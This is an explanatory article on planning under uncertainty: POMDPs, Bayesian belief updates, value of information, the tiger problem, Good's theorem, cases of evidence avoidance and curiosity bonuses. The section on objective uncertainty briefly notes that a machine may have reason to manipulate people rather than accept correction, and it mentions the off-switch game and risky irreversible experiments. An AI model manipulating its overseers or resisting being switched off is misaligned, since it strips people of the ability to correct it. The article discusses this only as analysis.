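# Agents that plan to reduce their own uncertainty, and the risks of information-seeking

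## Belief states and planning under uncertainty

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. It is studied in decision theory, control engineering and artificial intelligence. The agent making the choice may be a robot, a program or a person. A robot in an office building may not know which corridor it is in, and an assistant may not know what its employer would want. The agent can act on its best guess, or it can first try to improve the guess, for example by looking around or asking. Gathering information takes time, costs money and occasionally causes damage, so a good planner has to weigh learning more against proceeding with the task. This comparison can lead an agent to ask a question before a risky step, but it can also lead the agent to run a risky experiment.

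The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave the general framework. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) worked out the form of the solution when a fixed number of steps remain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected this work from control theory and operations research to AI planning.

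### The parts of a POMDP

Smallwood and Sondik illustrated their theory with a machine that needs maintenance. A similar toy problem with invented numbers can show every part of the model.

- **States.** The machine is either sound or faulty. The agent cannot see which.
- **Actions.** The agent can run the machine for an hour or repair it.
- **Transition probabilities**, $T(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. An hour's running breaks a sound machine with probability 0.1. A faulty machine stays faulty until the agent repairs it, and repair always works.
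- **Observations and their probabilities**, $O(o \mid s',a)$: the chance of seeing clue $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. Each hour's run ends with one item. If the machine is sound at that point, the item has a flaw 10% of the time; if it is faulty, 60% of the time. Repair produces no item and so no clue.
- **Reward**, $R(s,a)$. Running a machine that starts the hour sound earns 10, running a faulty one loses 10, and a repair costs 2. The accounts arrive only at the end, so the agent cannot read the machine's condition off its earnings.
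- **Discount**, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. Here it is 0.9.

If the agent can see the state directly instead of relying on observations, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). An agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state.

### Updating a belief

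An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a probability for each possible state. The full set of these probabilities is its belief state, written $b$. After each action and clue, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that prediction by how likely the clue is in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of the clue, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

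Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability that the machine is faulty, and runs it for an hour. A working machine may break down in that time, so before the agent looks at the item, the probability of a fault rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The agent then finds that the item is flawed. The probability that the machine is faulty and makes a flawed item is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168, and the probability that it is sound and makes one is 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072. The probability of a fault is therefore now 0.168/(0.168 + 0.072) = 0.7. One flawed item has made the agent fairly confident that the machine is faulty, though it began fairly confident that the machine worked. If the item had been good, the same calculation would have given a fault probability of about 0.147.

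An agent can also learn from seeing nothing special. Kaelbling and colleagues place an agent in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the others look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares. After moving east twice without seeing the goal, it assigns probability 0.736 to the easternmost square, even though all its observations were the same.

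### Why the belief is enough

An agent in a POMDP doesn't need to remember its whole history if it keeps track of its belief about the present state. The future depends on the past only through the present state, so an old clue helps predict the future only as evidence about that state, and the belief already accounts for that evidence. Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore face the same odds for every plan they might try.

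A single best guess would not be enough, because it leaves out how sure the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure the machine works and one that is 99% sure have the same best guess, but only the second should run the machine without checking it first.

Planning over beliefs turns a problem with hidden states into a fully observable one. The agent always knows its own belief, so the belief can serve as the state in an ordinary MDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief MDP. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that the only random element in how the belief changes is which observation the agent receives. Given the action and the observation, the update is deterministic.

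The reward in this new problem is the average reward over the states the agent thinks possible. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that if the agent's model of the world is correct, its beliefs match the true odds, so this average is its true expected reward, even though the agent seems to be rewarded for believing that things are going well.

Bayes' rule can only spread probability over the states on an agent's list of possibilities, so careful updating can't fix a bad list. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, tested an investment agent whose list of market conditions included one labelled "Crisis". The agent kept giving it a high probability while markets did reasonably well, and Dixon suspects the label had come to cover several different kinds of uncertainty.

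### The Bellman equation over beliefs

How good is it to hold a given belief, with $d$ steps left to act? The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, answers by working backwards from the end:

$$V_d(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\; V_{d-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

$V_d(b)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ with $d$ steps left. The first sum is the expected immediate reward from action $a$. The second sum covers every clue the action might produce, where $P(o \mid b,a)$ is the chance of that clue, $b_{a,o}$ is the belief the agent would then hold, and $V_{d-1}$ is the value of that belief with one fewer step left. The discount reduces the weight of future reward, and the $\max$ selects the best action. With no steps left, the value is zero.

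With two steps to go and a fault probability of 0.2, running the machine earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. The item has a flaw with probability 0.24. The fault probability then rises to 0.7, and the agent should repair the machine, because another run would lose 4 on average and a repair loses only 2. The item is good with probability 0.76, and a second run is then worth about 7.05. The expected value of the second step is therefore 0.24 × (−2) + 0.76 × 7.05 = 4.88, and the whole plan is worth 6 + 0.9 × 4.88 = 10.39. Repairing first and running afterwards is worth only −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. So the agent should run the machine first, then repair it if the item is flawed or run it again if the item is good.

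With one step left, the value of running falls linearly as the fault probability rises, while the value of repairing stays at −2. The lines cross at 0.6, and the agent's value at each belief is the higher of the two. Smallwood and Sondik proved that, for any finite number of steps, the best achievable value is likewise made of linear pieces and is convex (it bends upward). Beliefs near certainty therefore tend to be worth more than uncertain ones, which is why learning has value.

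Solving the equation exactly is hard because the number of possible histories is the number of actions times the number of observations, raised to the power of the number of steps (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026, *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*). With two actions and two observations, there are about a million histories at ten steps and a trillion at twenty. Real planners therefore approximate, and one way to reduce the computation is to skip reasoning about future observations where they seem unlikely to matter.

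### Unsure of the state, the rules or the objective

So far the agent has known everything except the machine's present condition. It might also not know how the machine behaves. Suppose it can see whether the machine works but does not know how fragile it is. Running the machine for an hour breaks it with probability either 0.1 or 0.3, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If the machine breaks in the first hour, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

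The same mathematics covers the unknown breakdown rate, which is one more fact about the world that the agent cannot see, and one that never changes. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes how uncertainty about the rules becomes uncertainty about the current state of a larger problem, whose states include what the agent has learned so far. Researchers call this larger problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its best policy balances trying things out against using what already works. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the Bellman equation accounts for what the agent would learn about the rules from each action.

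The third possibility is that the agent does not know its own objective. The same formal approach applies. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a Bayes-adaptive agent that keeps a belief over possible reward functions as well as possible rules, and maximises the average over the objectives it might have. But if the objective belongs to somebody else, the evidence has to come from what that person asks for, what they correct, and when they try to switch the agent off. The assistance game models this situation. A human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. Here too the agent needs an observation model, which links what people say and do to what they want, and this is much harder to get right than the flaw rate of a machine.

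The literature treats uncertainty about the state, the rules and the objective separately. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers uncertainty about the state under partial observability and uncertainty about the rules under exploration, and discusses the assistance game alongside the alignment of language models. Uncertainty about the state usually raises the question of whether to look before acting or check a result again. Dangerous experiments come mainly from uncertainty about the rules, because sometimes an agent can learn what an action does only by taking it, and it may not be able to undo the result. Uncertainty about the objective can give a machine reason to let people correct it or to manipulate them, depending on what it still has to learn and how it learns it.

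### Entropy and information gain

Uncertainty needs a measure. The usual one is Shannon's entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and largest when every state is equally likely. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit. Information gain is the amount by which an observation should reduce entropy on average. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) traces this measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley.

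In the machine problem, the fault probability just before the agent looks at the item is 0.28, which gives an entropy of 0.855 bits. Seeing a good item lowers the entropy to 0.603 bits. Seeing a flawed item raises it slightly, to 0.881 bits, because the fault probability moves from below 0.5 to above it and ends up slightly closer to 0.5. Weighted by how likely each item is, the average entropy after looking is 0.670 bits, so the information gain is about 0.185 bits. Although a single observation can increase the agent's uncertainty, the expected entropy after an observation is never higher than the entropy before it.

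The same quantity has a second form. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new belief has moved from an old one:

$$D(b' \,\|\, b) = \sum_s b'(s)\log_2 \frac{b'(s)}{b(s)}$$

The flawed item moves the belief by 0.55 bits and the good one by 0.07, and the weighted average is again 0.185. This version shows more clearly why the flawed item counts as informative, because it changed the agent's mind without making the agent more certain.

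An agent cannot eliminate all uncertainty. Even a machine known to be sound produces a flawed item one time in ten, and no amount of inspection makes it possible to predict which. Caron and colleagues distinguish this inherent randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can remove. An agent that confuses the two can keep studying noise indefinitely.

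Neither formula includes reward, so a clue about the colour of the machine's paint could provide a full bit of information and still be useless. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the best policy in a Bayes-adaptive problem reduces only the uncertainty that keeps the agent from getting higher returns. A curiosity bonus, which rewards information gain itself, gives the agent a different goal.

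### Learning by accident and learning on purpose

Any agent that updates its beliefs will learn something as it works, but it may not plan to. Suppose a second agent runs the machine and applies Bayes' rule to each item just as the first does, but plans each step as though no further items will arrive. It values the second step at 4.40, while the first agent valued it at 4.88. The difference of 0.48 is the value of information, which the second agent leaves out of every plan.

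Around 1960, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum recognized that an action can have two effects: it moves the system, and it changes how well the controller can later estimate the system. He called this dual control, and the biography *Alexander A. Feldbaum* on ipu.ru lists a series of papers on it published from September 1960 to February 1961. The idea carries over to POMDPs. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and one that crashes into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

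In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured how much the difference can hurt performance. Their controller had two steps to hold a number near zero while a steady force pushed it away. It could push back, but the strength and even the direction of the push's effect were unknown. Not knowing the strength is a reason for caution, since a big push can go badly wrong, but also a reason to push harder, because a big push reveals more about the effect of pushing. Bar-Shalom and Tse call pushing harder to learn more "probing".

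In one of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, the controller's best estimate of the lever's strength was zero. Under four of the five practical methods they compared, the controller did not push, because the expected effect of pushing was zero. It therefore had no new information about the lever at the second step, and the average cost was 24.10. The best possible first push, which they found by simulating 10,000 runs at a time, reduced the average cost to 17.60. Their own method, which took into account what the controller would learn from pushing, made it push too hard but still reduced the average cost to 18.70.

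Deliberate learning helped less in the other six cases. The controllers already had ordinary reasons to push the lever, and they learned about it as a side effect. A method that never planned to learn came within 5% of the lowest possible cost in all six. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this partly to the two-step horizon, which leaves little time to use what the controller learns.

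## What an observation is worth to a planner

The 0.48 that separated the two planners in the machine problem is an example of a quantity that the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined in 1966. Howard asked how much reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved before choosing. Wei writes the answer as a subtraction: what the agent expects to earn with the information, minus what it expects to earn without it. For a single choice and a clue $o$, this is

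$$VOI(b) = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a R(b_o,a) \;-\; \max_a R(b,a)$$

Here $b_o$ is the belief after the clue, and $R(b,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ under belief $b$. The clue lets the agent pick a different action for each thing it might see, instead of using one action for every case.

No observation is worth more than perfect information. Suppose the machine has a 0.28 chance of being faulty and there is one step left. A mechanic who could tell for certain whether it is faulty would raise the agent's average earnings from 4.40 to 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 2 = 6.64, so the mechanic's answer is worth 2.24. One item from the machine is a much noisier clue, worth 0.48.

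For longer plans, Wei compares two versions of the Bellman equation. In the closed-loop version, the agent expects to receive each observation before choosing its next action. In the open-loop version, it plans a fixed sequence of actions, as if it would receive no more observations. The value of information is the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value.

An open-loop planner loses reward only when ignoring future clues changes what it does now, so it does not always lose this difference in practice. In the machine problem, both planners run the machine first and respond to the item when it comes out, so they earn the same amount, though the open-loop planner underestimates how much it will earn.

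### Why an ideal planner never expects to lose by looking

An agent can always ignore a clue, so every plan that was possible without the clue is still possible with it. The value of information therefore can't be negative for an agent that plans perfectly.

The shape of the value function leads to the same result and also shows when an observation is worth nothing. In the machine problem, inspecting the item changes the probability of a fault from 0.28 to either 0.7 or about 0.147. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each inspection result, must be exactly 0.28, because an agent that expected to become more suspicious should be more suspicious already. But the values of the two beliefs, weighted the same way, average 4.88, while the average belief is worth only 4.40.

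This happens because the value function is convex. A straight line between two points on a convex curve never passes below the curve, and the average of the two values lies on that line. Jensen's inequality states the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[V(b_o)\big] \;\ge\; V\big(\mathbb{E}_o[b_o]\big)$$

Because the optimal value in a POMDP is convex, Laouar and colleagues can use this rule to show that closed-loop planning is at least as good as open-loop planning at every depth.

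The two sides are equal when the value function is straight between the possible new beliefs, which means that the same action is best after every observation. Suppose the agent has just repaired the machine and run it for an hour, and the fault probability is 0.1. A flawed item would raise it to 0.4 and a good one would lower it to about 0.05, but the agent should repair the machine only if the probability is above 0.6. With one step left, it will run the machine again whatever it sees, so inspecting the item is worth nothing, even though it yields about 0.09 bits of information. The same condition matters in the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a human switch it off, because a machine that would act the same way whatever the human decided gains nothing by waiting for the decision.

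Information gain limits how valuable an observation can be. Wei proves that the benefit of updating on the next observation lies between zero and a multiple of the square root of the information gain. An observation that cannot change the agent's beliefs is therefore worthless. But a large information gain does not guarantee that an observation is valuable, which is the weakness of a curiosity bonus.

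### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is a standard small test of whether a planner stops gathering information at the right time. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a pot of gold. Both arrangements are equally likely at the start. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door incurs a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which incurs a penalty of 1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening gives an average reward of −45.

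Reports for opposite sides cancel, so the agent's belief depends only on how far one side leads. Each extra report in the lead multiplies the odds that the tiger is on that side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Suppose the agent listens until one side leads by two and then opens the other door. Two reports in a row agree with probability 0.745, and if they disagree, the agent is back where it started, so it needs 2/0.745 = 2.7 listens on average. When it opens a door, the chance of meeting the tiger is 3%, which gives an expected reward of 6.7. Subtracting 1 per listen leaves 4.0 for the whole plan. The table repeats the calculation for other leads, assuming one play and no discounting.

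| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of listens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best plan is to stop listening at a lead of three, when there is still about one chance in 183 of opening the tiger's door. Opening is then worth 9.4 on average. A perfectly reliable answer would raise this only to 10, a gain of 0.6, but listening subtracts 1 from the reward, so no further report is worth getting. An agent that wanted certainty would never stop listening, because no finite number of reports provides it.

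If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent should wait for a lead of four, which is a smaller change than one might expect.

Planners often misjudge the value of information because they consider one observation at a time. Suppose the rules also let the agent walk away and receive nothing. After a single report, opening the better door is worth −6.5, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard, and one report has no value. Two reports agree with probability 0.745, and when they do, opening the door they favor is worth 6.7. The pair is therefore worth about 5.0, while listening twice reduces the reward by only 2. A planner that considers only one listen at a time would walk away, even though the game is worth 5.2.

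Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied how to choose which observations to make with sensors and medical tests. They point out that choosing greedily, one observation at a time, has no performance guarantee in general, and that choosing optimally can take a lot of computation. Even calculating the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete (as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle) in naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest models that link clues to a hidden cause. They found efficient methods for variables arranged in a chain, such as the readings of one sensor over time.

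### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in general terms that looking before choosing is worthwhile if looking is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of his argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains the proof with a table. Each row is an action, each column is a possible piece of evidence, and each cell holds the expected payoff of that action given that evidence. An agent that does not look must choose one row and receives that row's average. An agent that looks can choose the best cell in the column for the evidence it sees. The average of the column maximums is never less than the highest row average.

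In their example, one urn holds ten black marbles and another holds ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent may bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Betting without knowing which urn was selected has an expected payoff of 1. If the agent learns this first, it bets only when the urn holds black marbles, and its expected payoff rises to 1.5.

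The theorem rests on four premises:

- The evidence costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
- The agent expects to update by Bayes' rule, on evidence that shows exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.
- Looking does not itself change what the actions pay.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false and examines the proof's assumptions. The easiest one to see fail is the assumption that evidence has no cost. In the tiger problem, once the agent has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, listening again isn't worth the cost. When the other assumptions fail, an agent can have reason to refuse even free evidence.

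### Cautious agents that refuse free evidence

Expected utility theory counts a 1% chance of disaster as 1% of the disaster. Many people are more cautious, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that they can be rational. In Buchak's theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but gives it less weight than its probability. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses an agent that squares these probabilities, so an even chance of a gain counts as only a quarter of the gain.

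They give this agent one of 100 lottery tickets and a choice between two prizes. The safe prize pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The risky prize pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The risky prize pays more on average, $1,090, but the cautious agent values it at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = $990.10, so it takes the safe $1,000.

Now someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both prizes pay the same. If it is, the risky prize pays $2,000 with probability 10/11, which the agent values at about $1,653, so it will switch to that prize. Hearing the answer therefore amounts to taking the risky prize, which the agent currently considers worse. It should refuse the offer, and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid hearing the answer.

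In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. Any evidence that can change a decision may change it for the worse. The chance of being helped always outweighs this risk for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

An agent can also be cautious because it does not know the odds. Bradley and Steele consider an agent whose belief is a set of probabilities. In another version of the urn problem, the two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly one half, because any shortage in one urn is a surplus in the other, so the bet is worth 1. Once the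 agent learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3.

An agent that always chooses the option with the best worst case will decline the bet after learning which urn it is, and get nothing. It can foresee this, so it would pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, which excludes only options that are clearly worse. They prove that an agent following this rule never has to pay to avoid free evidence, though the rule still allows it to.

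The coin toss in this example is a hedge because it balances the unknown contents of one urn against those of the other, and learning the result removes the hedge. In an experiment with people, Kops and Pasichnichenko (*Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*) found that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that its value was correlated with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. This supports the prediction about human behaviour but leaves open whether the behaviour is rational.

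Caution can make an agent value information more or less. In the tiger problem with a lead of two, perfect information is worth about 6.5 to an agent that squares probabilities and 3.3 to an ordinary planner. The cautious agent values it more because it would remove the chance of meeting the tiger. In the lottery and the urns, caution works against information because the agent already has a safe option or a hedge and expects that learning more would lead it to give that up. Making an agent cautious to protect against rare disasters therefore doesn't guarantee that it will choose to check the facts.

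### Misreading evidence, and being seen to look

Good's proof uses the agent's own expectations. If the agent misunderstands its evidence, it can expect to gain from looking but lose on average. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem is allowed to walk away, and it believes the reports are 85% accurate when they are really coin flips. By its own calculation, the game is worth 5.2. In fact, it will listen nine times on average before one side leads by three, then open a door at random, for an average total of −54. Walking away without listening would have been better. An agent that suspects it has such a fault can have a good reason to refuse information.

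In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a case that doesn't depend on such a mistake about the set-up. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. A person who glances at it can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. Before looking, the person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Each ticket costs 60 cents, so neither is worth buying.

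If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours even by two to one and the person buys the even ticket. That ticket loses because the hand is at an odd number. The same happens at every position, so a person who knows this in advance should refuse to look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the person can't work out that the true position is the middle one, because the person doesn't know exactly which three positions the glance has left open. They accept that many philosophers disagree and think people can always tell what their evidence is. They also concede that the problem disappears if the glance makes the person confident enough of the middle position. With suitably priced tickets, their example works whenever each neighbouring position still has a probability above one quarter. Good's proof assumes that the possible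 pieces of evidence do not overlap, which excludes this case.

Information can also harm the person who obtains it when others know they have it. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound machine is worth 6 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on a price of 4, since keeping the machine is worth only 3 to the owner on average. Now suppose the owner inspects it for free, and the buyer knows this but not the result. The buyer would pay at most 5 for a machine of unknown quality, and knows that the owner would not sell a sound one for less than 6. The buyer therefore concludes that any machine for sale at 5 or less is faulty, and offers nothing. The inspection reduces the owner's expected payoff from 4 to 3.

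If the owner had inspected in secret, the price would have stayed at 4. The owner would have kept a sound machine and sold a faulty one, for an average of 5. So the inspection is harmful only because the buyer reacts to it.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that avoids their counterexamples. Under this principle, an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is biased and another if it is fair. The agent must also be free to choose a rule that gives the same action for every answer. A POMDP policy makes actions depend on observations in a similar way and can prescribe the same action whatever is observed, so an ideal planner can always ignore a clue.

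The cautious agents in the lottery and urn cases lack this freedom because they expect to abandon the plan they now prefer after hearing the news. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent would have no reason to avoid evidence if it could stick to its original plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. This would help the owner of the machine only if the buyer also believed that the owner would stick to the plan.

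### How approximate planners misjudge information

Planners that cannot solve the Bellman equation exactly make simpler mistakes. In the tiger problem, an open-loop planner treats listening as a penalty with no benefit, so it opens a door at once. A planner that treats its best guess as the truth also opens a door at once, because it expects a reward of 10 from whichever door it guesses is safe.

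QMDP is a more careful shortcut. It calculates how good each action would be if the agent could see the state, and then averages over the current belief:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

Wei explains that QMDP assumes the state will become fully visible at the next step. An agent that expects this has no reason to put effort into finding out the state, so QMDP does not plan to gather information.

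In the tiger problem, QMDP stops listening at the same point as the ideal planner, but only by luck. It scores listening at −1 + 10 = 9, because it assumes the tiger's location will be known immediately afterwards. It therefore keeps listening until opening a door scores more than 9, which happens at a lead of three. But if the agent could also wait silently for a reward of −0.5, QMDP would score waiting at 9.5 and choose it over listening. The agent would learn nothing and wait forever, because QMDP's formula doesn't distinguish actions that bring information from actions that only pass the time.

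Many planners use QMDP as a quick estimate to guide a deeper search. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) replaced such estimates with one that includes the sensing the agent will need later. The new estimate was slower to compute, but the search needed about a tenth as many simulated runs to converge on a plan. Total planning time fell most on problems that required a lot of information gathering.

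Search by simulation can also undervalue information that the agent will use only much later. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, examined POMCP, a popular method that simulates possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have scored highest so far. The penalty for asking a question appears immediately, but the benefit appears only in simulations that go on to use the answer well, perhaps many steps later. The search may therefore stop trying the question before it reaches the benefit. Pokharel added an entropy term to the rule that decides which actions to simulate, and the new planner did significantly better than POMCP on a test called the hallway problem.

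An entropy term can help when the agent badly needs information, as the hallway result shows, but it has no connection to the task, so it can also attract the search to the wrong information. Laouar and colleagues tested a planner called I-UCB POMCP, which favours actions with unpredictable observations, and it performed worst of the methods compared on all three benchmarks. They suggest that it pursued observations irrelevant to reward. An entropy term can also favour a noisy sensor, because its readings are unpredictable.

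### Skipping observations that are not worth the thought

Laouar and colleagues use the value of information to decide how much thinking to do. At each belief, their planner compares its closed-loop value with its open-loop value. If the difference is small, it stops considering separate futures for each possible observation and plans as if it would see nothing at that step. The rule for ignoring observations is

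$$\hat V^{OL}(b) \;\ge\; \hat V^{CL}(b) - \kappa\,\big|\hat V^{CL}(b)\big|$$

where $\kappa$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. A $\kappa$ of 0.02 means that the planner will ignore observations when doing so costs no more than 2% of the value. Both values assume that the planner will apply the same test at later steps, so it can act blindly for a while and start paying attention again as its uncertainty grows.

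Their algorithm, VOIMCP, applies this rule during a simulation-based search. It gives the search two copies of every action, one followed by the usual observation and one followed by a blank. The search then reduces the estimated value of the observing copy by the fraction $\kappa$, so it picks that copy only when the information seems worth the extra branches. This doubles the number of actions, but each blank copy has only one branch, while an ordinary action in one benchmark can lead to about 1.5 million observations.

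The planner gives up some reward in exchange, and Laouar and colleagues prove a limit on how much. With $d$ steps left and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$,

$$\big|V_d(b)-\hat V_d(b)\big| \;\le\; \kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

The guarantee is loose. With a discount of 0.95 and 20 steps, the most any policy could earn is about 12.8 times $R_{\max}$. A $\kappa$ of 0.01 limits the loss to about 2.6 times $R_{\max}$. A $\kappa$ of 0.1 guarantees nothing, because the limit rises to 25.7 times $R_{\max}$, which is the full difference between the highest and lowest possible totals.

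The experiments give better evidence that the method works. The three benchmarks were tracking a moving target on a 10 × 10 grid, collecting good rocks while avoiding bad ones, and chasing and tagging a target among obstacles. Each planner could run between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials. VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on all three. Its best settings for $\kappa$ were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, but any value from 0.01 to 0.2 consistently beat the other methods. Reducing $\kappa$ as the simulations accumulated, which in theory lets the search converge to the true optimum, improved the results by at most 2.5% to 4.1%, depending on the benchmark.

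VOIMCP also searched further ahead than every planner except the one that ignored all observations. Surprisingly, that planner beat the entropy-based planner on target tracking and rock collecting, and on rock collecting it also beat the standard search that VOIMCP builds on. With so few simulations, the standard search evidently used too much of its effort considering every possible observation and too little looking ahead.

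Laouar and colleagues expect the method to do badly when information is very valuable but its value is hard to discover through search. The planner may then keep choosing actions without observations and never find the better plan. Pokharel's delayed questions are a likely example, since the search would have to extend many steps ahead to reach the point where the answer matters.

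## Curiosity: information as a goal in itself

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. Heads and tails are equally likely, nothing depends on which it is, and lifting the cup takes a little time. A planner that values information only for its task would not lift it, even though looking would yield one bit of information, more than twice as much as the first report in the tiger problem.

A curious agent gets a reward for the information itself. In the simplest design, the designer chooses a rate $\beta$, in units of task reward per bit, and the agent maximises

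$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(R_t + \beta\, I_t\big)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the task reward at step $t$ and $I_t$ is the information gain. This agent lifts the cup whenever $\beta$ is greater than the cost of looking. If it already knew that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a look would yield only 0.47 bits, and it would look only if 0.47$\beta$ exceeded the cost. The coin's irrelevance to the task makes no difference.

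Curiosity can be hard to detect in a task where all the available information is useful. The ideal planner in the tiger problem opens a door at a lead of three, when it has learned about 0.95 of the one bit available. Waiting for a lead of four would add only 0.04 bits and lower the expected total by about 1, so a bonus changes the agent's behaviour only if $\beta$ is above about 26. An agent with a $\beta$ of 20 would therefore play the tiger problem exactly as the ideal planner does, but would give up as much as 20 in reward to look at the coin.

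### Rewards on beliefs

An ordinary POMDP has no place for such a bonus, because its reward depends on the state and the action, not on what the agent knows. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, removed this restriction. In their model, the ρ-POMDP, the reward is a function $\rho(b,a)$ of the belief and the action. One of their examples is the negative entropy, shifted so that it is never below zero:

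$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. The reward is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain.

Some tasks seem to need a reward for information itself. A robot that has to find a hidden object can succeed without ever seeing it, by ruling out every place but one. It has succeeded once it knows where the object is, and no single state or action marks that point. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose only task is to work out where it is.

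Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly specified problem would reward only its final use. They accept this for some cases, such as medical diagnosis, which fits an ordinary POMDP if the reward goes to a correct final guess. But a designer may separate the search for information from its use, as in the surveillance of an area where nobody yet knows what will turn up or how to respond. The belief reward then substitutes for rewarding uses that the designer could not list. This is a good practical reason to reward beliefs, but it means the agent has no way to tell a useful discovery from the coin.

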